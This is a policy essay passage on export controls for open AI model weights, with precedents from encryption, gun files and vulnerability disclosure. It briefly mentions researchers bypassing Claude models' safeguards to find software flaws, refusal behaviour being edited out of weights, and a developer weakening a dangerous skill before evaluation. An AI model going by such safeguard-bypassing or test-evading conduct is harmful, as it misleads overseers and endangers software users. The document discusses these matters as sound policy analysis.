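The exemption had little practical effect at the time, though, because Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models, had taken about 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, less than half the threshold. A licence to publish would also have been hard to design without ending open release. A Just Security article against blanket bans on software exports argues that controls on open models would force developers to check who their users are, which would destroy open access.

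The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it, so no company had to get a licence for model weights under it.

The rule would have given developers an awkward incentive to publish their weights, because publication removes an item from control. An American company with a model above the threshold would have needed a licence to give a copy to one hospital in Brazil, which was not among the 18 allies, but no licence to upload the file for anyone in the world to download, including armies and criminal groups.

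Few companies would give away an expensive model just to avoid export paperwork. The exemption is a stronger incentive for those that earn their money elsewhere, for example by selling chips or cloud computing. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, sees this strategy in China's free models, where developers give away the weights, sell the products and services around them, and profit from the resulting dependence. The exemption also makes a cautious, limited release less attractive, because weights shared first with a few vetted foreign researchers are still unpublished and so remain subject to the regulations throughout the trial.

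### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

The models the Commerce Department acted against had weights that had never left the developer's servers. According to Mayer Brown, the order that led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reportedly followed a US company's warning that researchers had bypassed the models' safeguards and could use the models to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks.

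The order was an "is-informed letter", which BIS uses to tell a single company that a particular export needs a licence. The letter cited two legal grounds. ECRA lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence when an item might be diverted to military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

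Both grounds were open to challenge. BIS had never treated access to a hosted model as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had advised that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its supporters think BIS lacks it. Mayer Brown also considered it unprecedented to base a worldwide licence requirement on a provision about particular countries' intelligence services. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's legal authority.

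The department soon relaxed the requirement for Mythos 5, exempting certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees on 26 June, and later lifted the controls on both models. R Street's *Model Panic* puts the worldwide outage at 18 days and argues that the episode helped Chinese open-weight developers and showed foreign customers that Washington could cut off their access. CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, likewise describes "whiplash" in American AI policy. The concern is reasonable, though neither organisation shows how many customers switched. Lifting the order did not settle whether access to a hosted model can be an export.

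The order's legal basis was weak, but it had an immediate effect because Anthropic could block its users' access. If the weights had already been published, the order would have failed in practice and probably in law, since section 744.22(b) covers only items subject to the regulations and published software is not subject to them. Read literally, the exemption might have let Anthropic escape the order by posting both models for anyone to download. The government would surely have fought that reading, but the text perversely allows it to be argued.

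### China's draft controls

Officials in China, the leading exporter of open-weight models, have been weighing similar questions. In July 2026 Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to their best models. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that the options included barring public release. Nine days after the Reuters report, President Xi Jinping publicly called for open source and sharing. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warned against treating his remarks as settled policy, because Xi had also asked for security and controllability, and the government had not yet decided how to balance these aims.

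On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted exports (MOFCOM, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models, AI agents and computing clusters. The draft excludes technology that has already entered the public domain through open-sourcing or academic papers. The public could comment until 15 November.

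*DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) describes a post by an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV. According to the post, the draft sets thresholds for large models: more than 10<sup>26</sup> training operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the world's ten most capable models. The Biden administration also used the 10<sup>26</sup> figure. The draft would also restrict models trained on "important data" and ban the export of those trained on "core data", whatever their size.

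谢 and 黄 (2026) report in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* that, according to a ministry spokesperson, the plan treats restricted technology as exported if it moves from China to another country. Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's machines is therefore an export, but letting foreigners use it through an app, a website or an API (a connection that lets other programs send requests to a hosted model) is not. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also reports that API access is excluded.

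Unlike the American rules, the Chinese draft covers new open releases of AI technology, but it would currently give them automatic licences, approved more or less on filing. The catalogue also bans some exports, including AI-driven technology for generating and mutating malicious code. Automatic licences are presumably unavailable for these, since Chinese law does not license banned exports.

Until the revised catalogue takes effect, exporters must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or let it pass into foreign control. They must state the recipient, country, purpose and expected price. Companies must judge for themselves whether they need to register, according to Yicai's *对拟增列的技术实施出口前登记管理的主要考虑和具体要求是什么？* (2026). The requirement appears to cover open releases, because the CCTV-linked account said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered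 and obtained the right to open-source their models and license them overseas.

The draft does not apply to Moonshot's K3 because that model has been public since July. K3.1 Pro is a different set of weights, which Moonshot posted on 4 November, when the registration duty was already in force. Its 2.8 trillion parameters alone put it within the draft's thresholds.

CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treats the draft as a possible shift away from China's long-standing support for open models. The release of K3.1 Pro suggests that China still allows open releases. Under the draft, however, the ministry would learn of major releases in advance and could end automatic licensing without a new law.

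The table compares the Chinese draft with the American measures.

| Measure | Posting new weights for everyone | Sending unpublished weights abroad | Hosted access from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| US regulations as BIS has usually read them | No licence | Subject to the rules; licence only where another provision requires one | Not an export |
| AI Diffusion Rule, 2025, never enforced | No licence | Licence for the most advanced closed models, except to recipients based in 18 allied countries | Not covered |
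| Order to Anthropic, June 2026 | Not addressed | Licence | Licence |
| China's draft, October 2026 | Automatic licence for restricted technology | Licence, automatic in some lower-risk cases | Not covered |

The Chinese draft controls the transfer of weights rather than hosted access, which is more sensible for preventing releases that can't be recalled. The June order put an emergency control on hosted access, the form of access that was easiest to undo, under regulations that let any developer publish its weights without asking permission.

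### Which chokepoints remain

An export control works when an identifiable exporter must transfer an item to a recipient whom officials can check, and when the recipient cannot easily get the item elsewhere. Model weights meet the first condition until the developer publishes them. They then fail it because there is no single exporter and anyone with an internet connection can be a recipient.

In other fields, the exemption for published information does limited damage because users need more than knowledge. Someone who has read a paper on turbine blades still needs special alloys and furnaces, which governments can control. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) similarly argues that developers lose control once weights are public, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, where a government can block a necessary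 step.

Chip controls constrain training much more than use. If one advanced chip manages 400 trillion operations per second in practice, a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes about 32,000 chips for three months. Running a compressed copy of K3.1 Pro takes about twelve. A smuggling network that US prosecutors broke up had moved at least $160 million worth of chips, which at $32,000 each would be enough to run about 400 copies. Chip controls may delay the next open model, but they will not stop a determined group from running the current one, let alone a smaller model that fits on a laptop.

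Cloud companies are more promising for large models, because most users will rent computing power instead of buying it. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) calls on governments to abandon export controls that fail to achieve their aims, but it too describes companies that provide access to models as often the best placed to deal with misuse. Sharma describes an American debate about sanctions and about making hosts liable for Chinese models. BIS would need clearer authority here, because its older opinions do not treat remote use as an export. A foreign host could also ignore BIS.

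The regulations also cover some activities, as well as the transfer of files. Americans anywhere in the world may need a licence for activities that support weapons of mass destruction or certain foreign military intelligence services. This rule might apply to an American engineer who adapts a published model for such a service, even though the model is free to download. It does not cover a user who needs no help, or an American who misuses a model at home, which is not an export problem.

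Protecting the weights themselves would require controlling the developer's decision to publish them. To do that, BIS would have to add weights to the short list of published files that stay under control, which includes certain encryption software and files for making guns. Such a rule would bind American developers, but China's Commerce Ministry now has the equivalent decision for the Chinese companies that publish most of the strongest open models.

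## Published files that stay controlled: encryption code and gun designs

US export rules make two exceptions to the principle that publication ends control. Some encryption software stays controlled after its author posts it, and so do files that a machine can use directly to make a gun. In both cases, officials worried more about what the file does when somebody runs it than about what a reader might learn from it. American courts have struggled with this distinction for decades, and it would be central to any rule on model weights.

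### Encryption code and the duty to give notice

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The US government used to treat encryption software as a weapon because foreign armies and spies could use it to hide their messages. In 1996 President Clinton moved control of most of it from the arms rules to the Commerce Department. *Encryption items*, section 742.15 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's export regulations, still follows his reasoning. It bases the control on the software's "functional capacity to encrypt information" rather than on any ideas the software conveys.

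Section 734.7(b) keeps published encryption software under control unless it meets the conditions in section 742.15(b). The source code must be publicly available, and it still counts as available if the author charges for commercial products built on it. If the code uses standard encryption methods, the author has nothing more to do. If it uses "non-standard cryptography", the author must email the web address or a copy of the code to BIS and to an office at Fort Meade, Maryland, home of the National Security Agency. The term roughly means methods that no recognised standards body has adopted and nobody has otherwise published.

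The author does not have to wait for a reply, and the rule sets no deadline for the email. But code with non-standard encryption stays controlled until the author sends the email, according to the Linux Foundation's *Non-Standard Cryptography*. It is therefore safest to send it before posting the code, as BIS advised in its older *Notification Requirements for "Publicly Available" Encryption Source Code*. Authors who post code online must send another email if its web address changes, but not if they update the code at the same address.

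Until March 2021, authors had to give notice of standard encryption too. BIS dropped that requirement in its *Export Administration Regulations Implementation of Wassenaar Arrangement 2019 Plenary Decisions* (2021) to reduce paperwork, and estimated that the number of notices would fall by 80 per cent.

The form of the code also matters. A compiled program, which a computer can run but people cannot easily read, is exempt only if the matching source code is public and meets the conditions. A printed book of encryption code is exempt, but BIS still applies its rules to the same code on a disk. Volunteers in Europe exploited this difference in 1997 by scanning printed books containing the source code of PGP, an email encryption program, and rebuilding it outside the United States.

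### Files that can make a gun

Section 734.7(c), which dates from 2020, covers files posted online that are ready to load into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. It applies only to files that produce a complete firearm, or its frame or receiver, the central part that US law treats as the gun itself. G-code, a list of movements for the machine to carry out, is one of the formats named in the rule. An author cannot release such a file from control by emailing BIS.

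The table shows how the two exceptions work.

| What someone publishes | Do the export regulations still apply? |
|---|---|
| Encryption source code in a printed book | No |
| Source code online, standard encryption | No, and no notice is due |
| Source code online, non-standard encryption | Not once the author has sent notice |
| Compiled encryption program with secret source code | Yes, though a licence exception may cover it |
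| Article explaining how a gun receiver works | No |
| File online, ready to print a gun receiver | Yes |

A design drawing that needs some conversion before a printer can use it is harder to classify. But the rule's basic question, whether a file can be used to make a receiver, is easy to answer because anyone with the right machine can test it.

### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 the US government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, from printing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced the explanation together from public sources and interviews. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out.

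In *United States v. Progressive*, Judge Robert Warren blocked publication that March. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide to building a bomb. But he reasoned that wrongly allowing publication could lead to nuclear annihilation, while wrongly blocking it would infringe the freedom of the press. He ruled for the government because the possible harm was irreversible, even though the danger was remote.

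The order lasted about six months. In September, while the magazine's appeal was pending, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* ran the article in its November issue. The article has been publicly available ever since. No appeals court ruled on whether the order was lawful.

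*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) treats the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying dangerous AI research. The Morland case gives that idea little support, because the order bound only one magazine and other people could work out the same facts. A reader of Morland's article still needed plutonium and an industrial state's factories to use it, and governments could control those, whereas someone who downloads a model needs only computers.

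### Encryption in court

Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department in 1992 whether he could publish it. Officials told him he would need an arms export licence. He sued, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled in his favour two to one. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other precisely, so the code was speech even though a computer could also run it. They held the licensing rules unconstitutional because officials had almost unlimited discretion, faced no firm deadline and were not subject to proper court review.

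*Bernstein* is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests because the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion, as Rozenshtein (2024) notes in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. The court had agreed to rehear the case with more judges, but in January 2000 the government relaxed its rules to let people publish encryption source code after giving notice. Snuffle stayed available, and Bernstein kept building on it. He first called his later cipher Salsa20 "Snuffle 2005", and a variant of it, ChaCha20, now helps secure web traffic.

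Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on the website for his computer law course. The Commerce Department told him that he could export the code in his printed textbook but needed a licence for the electronic version. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The judges compared code to sheet music, which musicians can read even though most people cannot.

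The Sixth Circuit still held that the government may regulate code, because code also makes computers do things. Such regulation must pass intermediate scrutiny, which means it must serve a substantial public interest and burden speech no more than necessary. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the licence requirement met this test, since the government had just changed its rules. Under the new rules, Junger could post his programs after sending an email.

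### Gun files in court

In May 2013, Defense Distributed, a Texas company, posted files for a mostly plastic single-shot pistol called the Liberator. Within days, the State Department ordered the company to take them down, and it did. By then people had downloaded the files about 100,000 times, and copies were circulating on file-sharing sites such as The Pirate Bay.

The company sued in 2015 and asked to post its files while the case continued. The Fifth Circuit refused in 2016, without deciding whether the files were speech. It reasoned that waiting would harm the company only temporarily if it later won, but posting the files could harm national security permanently, because they would stay online whatever the final ruling. The Liberator files had already spread permanently, so the ruling could only affect files the company had not yet posted.

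The federal government settled with Defense Distributed in 2018, and the company published files again. The Second Amendment Foundation, its fellow plaintiff, says in *Defense Distributed v. Platkin* that the State Department authorised this. Within days, a federal judge in Seattle blocked the arrangement at the request of several states. New Jersey's attorney general separately sent the company a cease-and-desist letter in July 2018, according to Courthouse News Service's *Third Circuit backs New Jersey’s crackdown on 3D-printed gun code* (2026). The state then made it a crime to distribute code for printing guns to people who are not licensed gun manufacturers, according to the Richmond Journal of Law & Technology's *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026).

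On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit unanimously rejected a challenge to that law. Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, wrote that the case "treads fresh ground" on the protection of computer code. *Challenge To 3D-Printed Gun Law Fails, 3rd Circ. Rules* (Capriel, 2026) reports that the court held that the First Amendment does not cover the distribution of "purely functional code". Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) adds that code can be protected speech, but Defense Distributed had not supplied enough facts to show that its own code was expressive.

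The court refused a rehearing in April, according to *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions* (Knapp, 2026). In August, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that appeals courts now disagree on whether communicative code is covered automatically or only with further signs of expressiveness. Other states have passed or proposed similar laws, according to *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier* by Everytown Law, a gun-control group that welcomed the ruling.

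New Jersey's victory lets the state prosecute people who distribute the files there, but it does not remove them from the internet, where the Liberator has circulated since 2013.

### Are weights speech?

Model weights don't fit well on either side of the distinction. Nobody can learn anything by reading a weight file, but researchers learn a great deal by experimenting on weights. For example, they trace which internal patterns lead a model to refuse a request, then change those patterns and see what happens. The industry letter posted by Microsoft lists the ability to inspect and modify a model among the defining features of open weights.

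Rozenshtein argues that weights are mainly instructions for a machine, whereas people use source code to express ideas to each other. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) also treats weights as predominantly functional, which would make sharing them conduct rather than speech. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They still class restrictions on open release as a prior restraint, the legal term for stopping publication in advance. A typical release also includes code and a technical report, so a ban on the whole package would affect some protected speech.

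On the other side, Paradis argued in Lawfare in July 2024 that large language models have a claim to be "pure speech", because they are made from human expression and model it. Restrictions on them would then face strict scrutiny, under which the government must show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) relies on the public's right to receive information and on the expressive choices developers make in training. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argues more directly that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict publishing open models.

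Weights may still be protected speech even though people cannot read them, since people cannot read the numbers in a music file either, and music is protected. But a model produces sentences that nobody composed, whereas a music file reproduces a particular performance. TechFreedom's argument about the right to receive information is also stronger for a model's answers than for its weights. A government could restrict the weights and still let everyone read the hosted model's answers.

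Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a more persuasive middle position. It argues that weights are not necessarily anyone's expression, but accepts that some AI laws could still be unconstitutional, and suggests weaker protection for models as tools that people use to express themselves. This is close to the Sixth Circuit's approach to code, and if courts follow it, intermediate scrutiny seems the most likely outcome. Under the Third Circuit's approach, the result would depend more on who is publishing and why. A university that releases weights with a paper so that others can test its findings could offer much better evidence of expression than a company that releases a product.

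### Safeguards for a licensing scheme

Lawmakers who follow Vagle's advice to build First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme could start by fixing the defects that the Ninth Circuit panel identified in *Bernstein*. The law would define which models need a licence and the grounds for refusing one, and would give officials a fixed number of days to decide. To block a release, officials would have to go to court under the *Freedman* rules for film censorship.

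The deadline is the hardest of these to apply to weights. A court can still stop later screenings of a film shown after a censor missed the deadline, but if a developer uploads a dangerous model after an agency misses its deadline, a later ruling cannot recover the copies. A workable scheme could let a judge extend the hold for a short, fixed period when officials bring evidence of a specific danger. Without a fixed limit, extensions would become the open-ended delay that the *Bernstein* panel condemned.

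The digital rights group CDT (2024) advised the US government that it might have to tailor its policy on open models to the First Amendment. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) concludes that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating these models.

The current American review of advanced models would be a poor template. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls it a de facto licensing system and notes that, as of October, the government had not yet published the framework, so it was unclear which models were covered. If Congress made this voluntary review compulsory and extended it to open weights, developers would need permission under criteria they could not read.

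### What a notice rule could do

The encryption notice works because the author is identifiable, knows when publication will happen and can comply with almost no effort or expense. The same is true of a company that releases a large model, so the mechanism passes the transfer test. It is also the easiest to defend in court because the developer needs nobody's permission, although the developer could object to being forced to disclose information.

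A notice rule for weights would need to differ from the one for encryption code. BIS does not ask for a new notice when code changes at the same web address, but a developer could replace a harmless model with a dangerous one at the same address, so each new set of weights would need its own notice. But a rule that covered every fine-tuned version would send officials too many emails, given how many models people have derived from Alibaba's Qwen alone. A threshold based on training computation or measured ability would keep the number manageable.

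Lawmakers should not copy the encryption rule's condition that a compiled program is released from control only if its source code is published. The nearest thing to source code for a model is its training data and training code, which most open-weight developers keep secret. If lawmakers copied the rule literally, nearly all of these developers' models would stay under control, however harmless.

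How useful the notice is would depend on when it is sent. If developers could email officials at the moment of upload, as the encryption rule allows, officials would learn where the file is and whom to call, but they would not have time to test the model or warn hospitals and software companies before its release. Notice two or four weeks earlier would give them that time, and it would not amount to a licence requirement if the law did not let officials block the release.

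After the first download, a notice cannot stop anyone from copying or using the model. It would still give officials a record of the exact file and a contact at the developer, which they could use to identify copies on public sites and send out warnings about a newly discovered danger. The notice would not show who holds private copies.

### What a carve-out for dangerous files could do

The gun rule depends on a file having one function that officials can check. Some AI models might meet that condition, such as a small model trained only to design toxins or to disguise malicious software. General-purpose models do not, because the same weights that draft contracts and translate letters may also find security flaws. Their skill at finding flaws depends on the user's instructions, the tools connected to the model and any further training. A gun file either makes a receiver or doesn't, but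 a model's success rate at break-ins might rise from one in fifty to one in two after somebody fine-tunes it.

A carve-out for general-purpose models would therefore need a measured threshold, such as a success rate on a set of hacking tasks, and the test would have to include fine-tuning the model. Otherwise a developer could pass by weakening the dangerous skill before release, and users might restore it afterwards through fine-tuning. Such a rule would resemble a licensing scheme more than section 734.7(c), and would need the same legal safeguards.

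A carve-out would probably stop most American companies from releasing controlled weights, because they have assets and executives to protect. Even Defense Distributed, which was founded to defy gun control, took down the Liberator files when the State Department told it to. But a carve-out would not stop a Chinese developer from uploading weights to a server in China.

A carve-out would retain some legal force that an ordinary export control loses after the first download. If it covered Kimi K3, for example, each copy on an American server would be subject to the regulations again, and Hugging Face might need a licence to serve the model to foreign users. Prosecutors could also pursue identifiable distributors, and hosts would have a legal reason to take the files down.

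None of this would affect someone who already has the file or who downloads it from a foreign host, such as Alibaba's large repository, ModelScope. A carve-out can make a dangerous model harder to find and riskier for a company to distribute. But it probably cannot make the model unavailable, since the Liberator files stayed available despite a takedown order that came within days of their release.

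## How software flaws are disclosed

Coordinated disclosure depends on published software flaws becoming less useful to attackers as users install the fix. A file for printing a gun, by contrast, works as well today as when somebody first posted it.

People often discuss two problems with open weights as if they were one. A model may itself have a flaw, and nobody can repair every copy. It may also find flaws in other software, which its makers can repair.

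### From discovery to installation

Suppose a researcher finds that a specially written email makes a popular mail server run the sender's commands. She sends a private report explaining how to reproduce the fault to the vendor, the company or volunteer project that maintains the program. The vendor confirms the fault, finds out which versions have it and writes a patch. Until the patch is ready, both sides keep the details secret under an embargo. The vendor then releases the patch with an advisory, a public notice of who is at risk and what to do, and users install the patch.

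If the vendor doesn't answer, the researcher can turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* describes how its staff check the report, decide whether to take the case and try to reach the vendor. They usually send the researcher and the vendor a draft advisory one to two weeks before publication. In September 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA replaced the Carnegie Mellon platform for handling such cases with one it runs itself, according to *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (French, 2026).

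A fix can pass through a long chain of companies before it reaches the user. A chip company may fix its driver and send the patch to phone makers, who must include it in their own updates before phone owners can install it. Willis (2025), of Google's security research team Project Zero, argued that the flaw is fixed for the owner only once the update is installed. Project Zero therefore began to announce the vendor and product affected about a week after reporting each flaw. The announcement leaves out the technical details but lets companies further down the chain know to expect a fix.

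### Deadlines

Project Zero's researchers used to let vendors decide when to publish flaws. After more than a decade, many fixes still took over six months and some never came, according to a policy explanation by Project Zero (2019). A vendor has little reason to hurry if it thinks nobody else knows about a flaw except the person who reported it.

CERT/CC gives vendors 45 days to fix a flaw, then publishes it whether or not a patch exists. This rule took effect in October 2000 (CERT/CC, 2000). CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows earlier publication if attackers are already using the flaw, and later publication if the fix requires changing a technical standard. CERT/CC considers 45 days already hard for a large organisation to meet and doubts that a shorter deadline would help.

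Google's Project Zero gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw it reports to them. Until November 2026, if a vendor met that deadline, Project Zero waited another 30 days after the patch before publishing the details. It now publishes on day 90 regardless of when the vendor patches (Silvanovich 2026, *Policy and Disclosure*). Details of a flaw patched on day 47 therefore come out on day 90 instead of day 77, and details of one patched on day 90 come out that day instead of on day 120.

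Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced shorter deadlines for flaws that the company's staff find with Claude and then review.

| Who reports the flaw | Usual deadline | If attackers already use the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Likely to be shorter |
| Project Zero | 90 days; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | 7 days |
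| Anthropic | 90 days; for reports from 1 January 2027, 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others | 7 days |

Vendors mostly meet these deadlines. By July 2025 they had fixed 95.5 per cent of the 2,131 flaws that Project Zero counted under its 90-day rule, some of them during a two-week grace period. Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* records only five exceptions in 12 years. One was for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors, for which the embargo lasted 216 days.

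### Standards and legal duties

Two international standards describe the vendor's role in handling software flaws. ISO/IEC 29147 covers dealings with outsiders, such as receiving reports and publishing advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers investigating and fixing flaws internally. Neither sets a fixed deadline for patches.

The EU has added deadlines for reporting flaws to the authorities. Since 11 September 2026, its Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices to report any flaw in their products that they know attackers are exploiting. The manufacturer must send a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. It must also inform affected users. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent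 of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Manufacturers do not have to file these reports for a flaw that nobody is exploiting. From December 2027, however, they will also have to maintain a coordinated disclosure policy and provide security updates throughout a product's support period.

These rules apply to a company that builds an office assistant on Alibaba's Qwen and sells it in the EU. It is less clear whether a weight file alone is a product under the act, because the act defines software as computer code. The act also largely exempts open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. The EU's AI Act separately requires incident reports for the most capable models.

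### How long should a deadline be?

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a vendor choosing when to release a patch and a public body, such as CERT/CC, choosing when to publish the flaw. Faster patching costs the vendor more, but delay increases users' losses because some attackers find the flaw themselves. The vendor bears only part of those losses, so it typically patches later than would be best overall. A deadline makes delay more expensive for the vendor, but if the vendor misses it, attackers can read about the flaw before users have a patch.

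A simplified example with invented numbers shows how these effects combine. Suppose patching on day t costs the vendor 2,025/t. Attacks cause losses of 1 a day while the flaw is secret and 4 a day once it is public, and they stop when the patch comes out. The vendor bears a quarter of these losses.

Without a deadline, the vendor patches on day 90, which minimises its cost of 2,025/t + 0.25t, where t is the day of the patch. The total cost to everyone is 2,025/t + t, which is lowest on day 45. Once the flaw is public, each further day costs the vendor 1 instead of 0.25, so day 45 also minimises the vendor's cost.

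| Deadline | Vendor patches on | Cost of patching | Losses from attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 90 | 22.5 | 90 | 112.5 |
| 60 days | Day 60 | 33.75 | 60 | 93.75 |
| 45 days | Day 45 | 45 | 45 | 90 |
| 30 days | Day 45 | 45 | 90 | 135 |

The 30-day deadline is worse than no deadline. The vendor still patches on day 45, because going faster would cost it more than it would save, so users spend 15 days with a public flaw and no patch.

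If AI cuts the cost of patching to a quarter, the best deadline falls by half, to between 22 and 23 days. But if attackers using AI find so many flaws that secrecy no longer protects anyone, losses are 4 a day from the start. Publication then adds neither harm nor pressure on the vendor, who patches on day 45 whatever the deadline. So the case for a 30-day rule depends mainly on whether vendors can patch faster.

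Silvanovich's schedule shortens the disclosure deadline in steps because of two concerns vendors raised with Project Zero. An immediate cut could expose users while vendors were still improving their processes, and some companies might stop trying to meet a deadline they thought impossible.

Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang tested whether vendors patch flaws faster once they are public in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010). They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that published flaws. Disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch on any given day. For a vendor with a 1 per cent daily chance of patching a secret flaw, disclosure would cut the average wait from 100 days to about 40. Open-source vendors patched faster than closed-source ones, and all vendors responded faster to severe flaws.

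The researchers could not randomly assign which flaws became public. Flaws that leak early may be more obvious and easier to fix, so the estimate may overstate the effect of publication. A second dataset gave consistent results but could have the same bias. Still, the finding agrees with Project Zero's experience. One vendor responded 40 per cent faster to the team's reports over seven years, and another began releasing security updates twice as often.

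### How quickly attacks follow a patch

Attackers can learn about a flaw from its patch by comparing the program before and after the update. They then work out how to attack anyone who has not installed it. Mandiant, Google's incident response company, estimated that the average time from a patch to the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023. Attackers were speeding up before AI models could do much of this work.

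Silvanovich now considers zero a reasonable, though imperfect, estimate of that time, because language models can work out the flaw and write the attack. This is an expert judgement rather than a measured average, but Project Zero has relevant experience, since it now finds several flaws a week in programs where it used to find a few a year. Anthropic also reports that different people now find the same flaw more often, which makes a long embargo less likely to hold.

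The flaws that AI finds may also be more serious. In a Google analysis, they were more likely to let an attacker run programs on someone else's computer (Kovacs, 2026, *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery*). That may be partly because of what people ask the models to look for.

If attackers can work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, secrecy effectively ends when the patch comes out. Google and Anthropic have drawn different conclusions from this. At Google, Silvanovich dropped the 30 days of secrecy after a patch, arguing that it gives users a false sense of safety. Anthropic will still wait 30 days, down from 45, before it shares full technical details. Silvanovich's argument seems stronger for widely used programs, where attackers have strong reason to study the patch and network defenders rarely have time to. The extra month could still help for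 obscure programs that few attackers are watching.

Faster attacks also weaken an older defence of strict disclosure deadlines. Project Zero used to argue that publishing an unpatched flaw did little to help attackers, because turning a report into a working attack took considerable skill and effort. That is much less true if a model can turn the report into an attack.

### EternalBlue and WannaCry

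Even when a vendor produces a patch in time, users may not install it. In 2017, unpatched computers let a single flaw in Windows cause damage around the world.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote EternalBlue, a program that exploited a flaw in how Windows shares files over a network. The agency reportedly used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw. After learning that someone had stolen the program, the NSA reportedly warned Microsoft, which released a patch for supported versions of Windows on 14 March 2017. On 14 April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue online.

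WannaCry struck on 12 May, 59 days after the patch. It encrypted a computer's files and demanded a ransom, then used EternalBlue to copy itself to other unpatched machines without anyone clicking on anything. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. A British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, slowed it the same day by registering a web address he had found in its code. The program shut down if that address responded.

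The WannaCry attack disrupted at least 81 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services in England's National Health Service (NHS), according to *Investigation: WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS* (2017), a report by Britain's National Audit Office. The report estimated that the NHS cancelled about 19,000 appointments. Most of the infected NHS machines ran Windows 7, for which a patch was available. NHS Digital, the service's technology body, had told trusts in March and again in April to install it. It had also inspected the security of 88 trusts before the attack and passed none of them, but it had no power to make them improve.

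Hospitals have practical reasons to delay updates. An update may interrupt care or stop a scanner from working, and some medical equipment depends on old versions of Windows that the hospital cannot update itself. Some NHS computers still ran Windows XP, although Microsoft had ended general support for it in 2014. Microsoft made an XP patch available to everyone only after WannaCry had begun to spread.

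In June another attack, NotPetya, used EternalBlue, 105 days after the patch and more than six weeks after WannaCry had made the flaw world news. The NSA's years of secrecy left everyone exposed for longer than necessary, but by May 2017 the remaining problem was that many users had not installed the patch. WannaCry's victims had 59 days to do so, but future victims may have hardly any time if an attacker can now build a comparable weapon from the patch itself.

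### Gold Eagle

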